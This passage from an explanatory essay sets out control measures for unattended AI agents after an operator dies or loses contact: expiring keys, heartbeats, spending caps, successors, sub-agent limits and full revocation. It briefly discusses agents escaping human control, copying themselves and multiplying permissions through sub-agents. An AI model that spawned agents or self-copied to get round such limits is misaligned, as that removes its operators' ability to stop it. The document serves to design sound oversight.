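The daily harm $h$ should be the harm of running on minus the harm of entering the fallback state. It may rise as mistakes build on one another, which is a reason for a shorter wait. When stopping would do more harm than running on, as with the hospital monitor and Voyager 2, $h$ is negative and no wait is long enough to justify a stop.

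Finally, the formula treats the operator as passive until the stop. A warning can prevent most false stops, which is why a lane-keeping car alerts the driver to take over before it brakes. If a message the day before the stop brought back nine out of ten operators who had only forgotten, the average cost of a false stop would fall from $500 to $50, and the best wait in the first example would be 3.9 days.

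### Narrow permissions and spending caps

A timer limits how long an agent runs unattended. Its permissions limit how much harm it can do in that time.

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. They argue that software should check an agent's authority every time it uses a tool. Many systems instead give the agent a broad credential at the start and keep relying on it. The difference matters most when the operator is away. If the investor starts the agent in March with permission to trade until June, a check at every trade will stop it from trading in July, which a single check in March cannot do.

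Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, within the authority that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They also want people to be able to intervene while the agent is working. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet the first three conditions, and they list enforcement while an agent runs among the main unsolved problems.

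For the trading agent, narrow permission might mean a key that can trade two currencies on one exchange but cannot withdraw money. The investor's agent instead has the secret key to the whole wallet. The investor would have done better to keep most of the money in a separate wallet and give the agent only what it needed to trade.

Operators should cap an agent's total spending as well as each payment, because an agent can get round a limit on single trades by splitting them. A cap of $200 a day, for example, limits spending to $1,200 over a six-day wait. A spending cap does not limit losses from borrowing, so operators should also limit how much the agent can borrow, or forbid borrowing.

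A small balance also limits how long an agent can run, but only if the agent loses money. If the agent is profitable, the exchange could automatically move anything above $500 to an account the agent cannot use.

The exchange or bank should enforce these caps, because a fault in the harness could disable any cap that the harness enforces. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose limits on the kinds of payment agents can make, and procedures for freezing the accounts of agents that have escaped human control. They also point out that very strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrency, where nobody may be able to reverse a payment or identify who made it.

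One of their suggestions is that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person has explicitly told them to use it. This would not restrain the investor's agent, which has that instruction. If no bank runs the wallet, the operator has to build the cap into the wallet before the agent starts.

### Leases and heartbeats

To stop an agent with a command, someone must notice a problem and send the command. A lease needs no such action, because it is a permission that expires at a set time unless someone renews it. This makes it especially useful after an operator's death, when the agent may never receive notice of it and nobody else may know the agent exists.

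A heartbeat is a regular signal that the operator is still there. An operator can have the exchange issue a short-lived key and replace it only while the heartbeat continues. Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that such keys limit how long an agent's authority lasts after it loses its controller. But this works only if the exchange checks the key every time the agent uses it.

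The heartbeat has to come from a person. If a script on the investor's laptop sends it, it shows only that the laptop is on, and the script could keep renewing the key for years after the investor dies. A password typed once a week would be better evidence that the investor is alive and still has access, though someone else might know it.

A single expiry date can do harm. If the agent's key expires while the agent still owes borrowed currency, it can no longer buy the currency back. The exchange should therefore issue separate keys for opening and closing trades, each with its own expiry date.

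Suppose the investor renews both keys every Sunday, the opening key for one week and the closing key for three. If the investor dies on a Tuesday, the agent cannot open new trades from the following Sunday, but it has two more weeks to return what it borrowed. Then the closing key expires too, and the money stays in the exchange account until the heirs claim it. These limits take effect even if the agent never learns of the death.

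### A named successor

The operator should name a successor in advance and arrange for the exchange or host to contact that person when a lease lapses. The investor's daughter would then have learned of the agent within about a week of the death instead of two months later.

At first the successor should be able only to stop the agent and read its records. They should be able to give it new instructions or take its money only after somebody has confirmed the investor's death. Otherwise a successor could gain control just by keeping the investor away from a computer for a week. The successor's ability to stop the agent is also useful while the investor is alive, for instance if the investor loses a password.

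An organisation needs a successor outside itself, such as a law firm, because its members may all leave when it closes. A group that governs an agent by online vote could also set a rule that returns the money to its members if a year passes without a valid vote.

Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible company director could not approve an agent without some way to limit and revoke its authority. They draw on negligence law, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm. Adding a second name to an account is a very small burden, so leaving it out would be hard to justify.

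### Limits on creating other agents

An agent that can create other agents can multiply its permissions. If the trading agent creates ten sub-agents, each with its own cap of $200 a day, together they can spend $2,000 a day. A sub-agent should therefore draw on its parent's budget, have no permission that its parent lacks, and lose its credentials no later than its parent does. Surapani and colleagues likewise say that in a well-designed system, authority narrows as one agent passes it to another.

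Expiry dates also deal with sub-agents that an operator has forgotten, because their keys lapse without anyone having to remember them.

None of this restrains a copy that has its own money and computer. Blycha and colleagues warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre, and they expect broad economic instability if unregistered agents can do this while the law lags behind. That forecast is speculative, but operators should still take the simple precaution of withholding credentials for renting computers or opening accounts from any agent that doesn't need them.

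### Renewing consent

A weekly heartbeat shows that the investor is still there, but not that they still want what the instructions say. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that approvals can outlive the circumstances that justified them, a particular problem for scheduled agents, which run on stored permission with no user present.

The operator should therefore reapprove the instructions themselves, perhaps once a year, and whenever circumstances change. An investor who told an agent to take risks at 40 may want something safer at 65.

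### Why ending a process does not end its authority

Suppose the investor's daughter finds the agent's harness on the rented computer and shuts it down. An order the agent placed yesterday may still be waiting at the exchange, to be filled if the price falls. A transfer may be due on Friday. A sub-agent on another computer may have its own key. Zhu and Wang list several events that people might mistake for a complete stop, and each has an equivalent here.

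| What the daughter observes | What it establishes | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange acknowledges her request to cancel | The exchange has received the request | Work already under way finishes |
| The harness is no longer running | That one program has ended | Scheduled transfers and sub-agents continue |
| The agent's key no longer works | The exchange refuses new orders that use it | Orders it had already accepted go through |
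| One exchange has nothing outstanding | That exchange is clear | A transfer already on its way reaches another exchange |

Shutting down everything the agent has touched would also be a mistake. Zhu and Wang give the example of a remote worker program that serves two clients. The first client's work has left a message in a queue and a reservation with a supplier, so the worker could complete the reservation even after that client's program has ended. Deleting the worker would prevent this but also destroy the second client's work, which nobody has asked to stop.

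Their method for a complete stop has five parts:

1. Record that the old permission has ended, and refuse to issue any new authority under it.
2. Place a block at every service where the agent could still cause an effect, so that the service rejects anything that relies on the old permission.
3. Account for everything that each service accepted before its block took effect.
4. Match every message or transfer that left one service with its arrival at another.
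5. Let shared work continue only if another current permission is sufficient by itself, and formally move the work to that permission.

The fourth step is easy to overlook because two exchanges may each correctly report nothing outstanding while money is still moving between them.

There are three possible results: the old permission has ended, it is still active somewhere, or nobody can tell. A lack of response always counts as "nobody can tell", however long the daughter waits, so if an exchange stops answering, she should not assume that the agent's orders have gone. The system should treat an operator's silence differently. If the investor stops answering, it should eventually assume the worst and stop.

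Zhu and Wang tested the method on 17 scenarios in a simulation with no outside services. When the program only cancelled the task, or only recorded the end of the permission, an action scheduled earlier still went through. When the program also placed the blocks, the action did not go through, even after a restart. This is good evidence that the logic works, but it does not show that real banks and exchanges offer the blocks and records the method needs.

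The guarantee also has limits that more testing would not remove. It covers only the services on the operator's list, and it cannot undo a payment that has gone through. If a service offers no way to query it, block it or confirm that work has ended, and its permissions never expire, the answer for that service must remain unknown. For example, nobody can revoke the secret key of an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet. The daughter would have to move the money to a new wallet, and anyone with a copy of the old key could still take whatever arrived at the old one.

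Operators should not assume that their software's stop button does all this. Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks in *Stop Means Stop* and found that their stop controls were incomplete. A complete stop therefore depends heavily on preparation. The investor should keep an up-to-date list of every service, credential and sub-agent, because it may be impossible to reconstruct one after the death.

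### What the limits cost

The formula underestimates the harm from frequent false stops, because people respond to them by lengthening the wait or switching off the timer. A warning before each stop helps, and so does a mild fallback. If the trading agent only stops opening new trades, a false alarm costs the investor a few days' profits and is easy to reverse, whereas selling everything may mean paying fees and tax.

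The fallback may also fail when someone needs it. Voyager 2's spare receiver had been faulty for some time before the computer switched to it, but nobody had noticed. The investor could let the keys lapse on purpose once a year to check that the agent closes its trades, that the message reaches the daughter and that she knows what to do.

After 50 Sundays, the investor may renew the keys out of habit, without looking at what the agent has done. The heartbeat will then show only that someone is alive. The problem grows with the number of agents. On Moltbook, where the average owner had about 88, weekly renewals would come to about a dozen a day for each owner.

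Operators may review renewals more carefully if they are asked less often and shown more each time. One renewal could cover a group of agents and list what had changed, such as a new sub-agent or a large loss. Agents that can spend money need weekly renewal, but it is hardly necessary for those that can only read public information. The software could also cut back permissions that an agent has not used, so that careless renewal does less harm. None of this guarantees that operators will be attentive, so a spending cap is still worth having even when the renewals look perfect.

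These limits are much harder to impose on some infrastructure. Reid and colleagues describe open environments where agents persist on public infrastructure with no central authority. An organisation that puts an agent there cannot control the whole system, and the controls it would need depend on shared rules and collective action. Some networks are designed without an off switch because their users do not want a company or government to be able to shut them down. That is reasonable for people living under a hostile government, but the same design also protects an agent whose owner has died.

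An operator who uses such a network should treat the launch as the last chance to set limits. The program must include the expiry date, and the agent must not be able to refill its budget. It also helps if the agent depends on something that can lapse, such as a paid subscription to a language model. If the network cannot enforce an expiry date and the agent can pay for everything itself, the operator should not give the agent lasting authority there.

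### Limits in order of priority

An operator who has time for only some of these precautions should start at the top of the list:

1. For death, use credentials that expire unless a person renews them. They work even if nobody else knows that the agent exists.
2. For inattention, cap total spending and borrowing, and make every sub-agent share the cap.
3. For lost contact, set a timer and a fallback state, and test both.
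4. For lost keys, give a second person a way to stop the system without them.
5. For an organisation that may dissolve, name a successor outside it and decide in advance who gets the money.
6. For a system with no operator by design, fix an end date and a budget before launch, because nobody will be there to renew anything.
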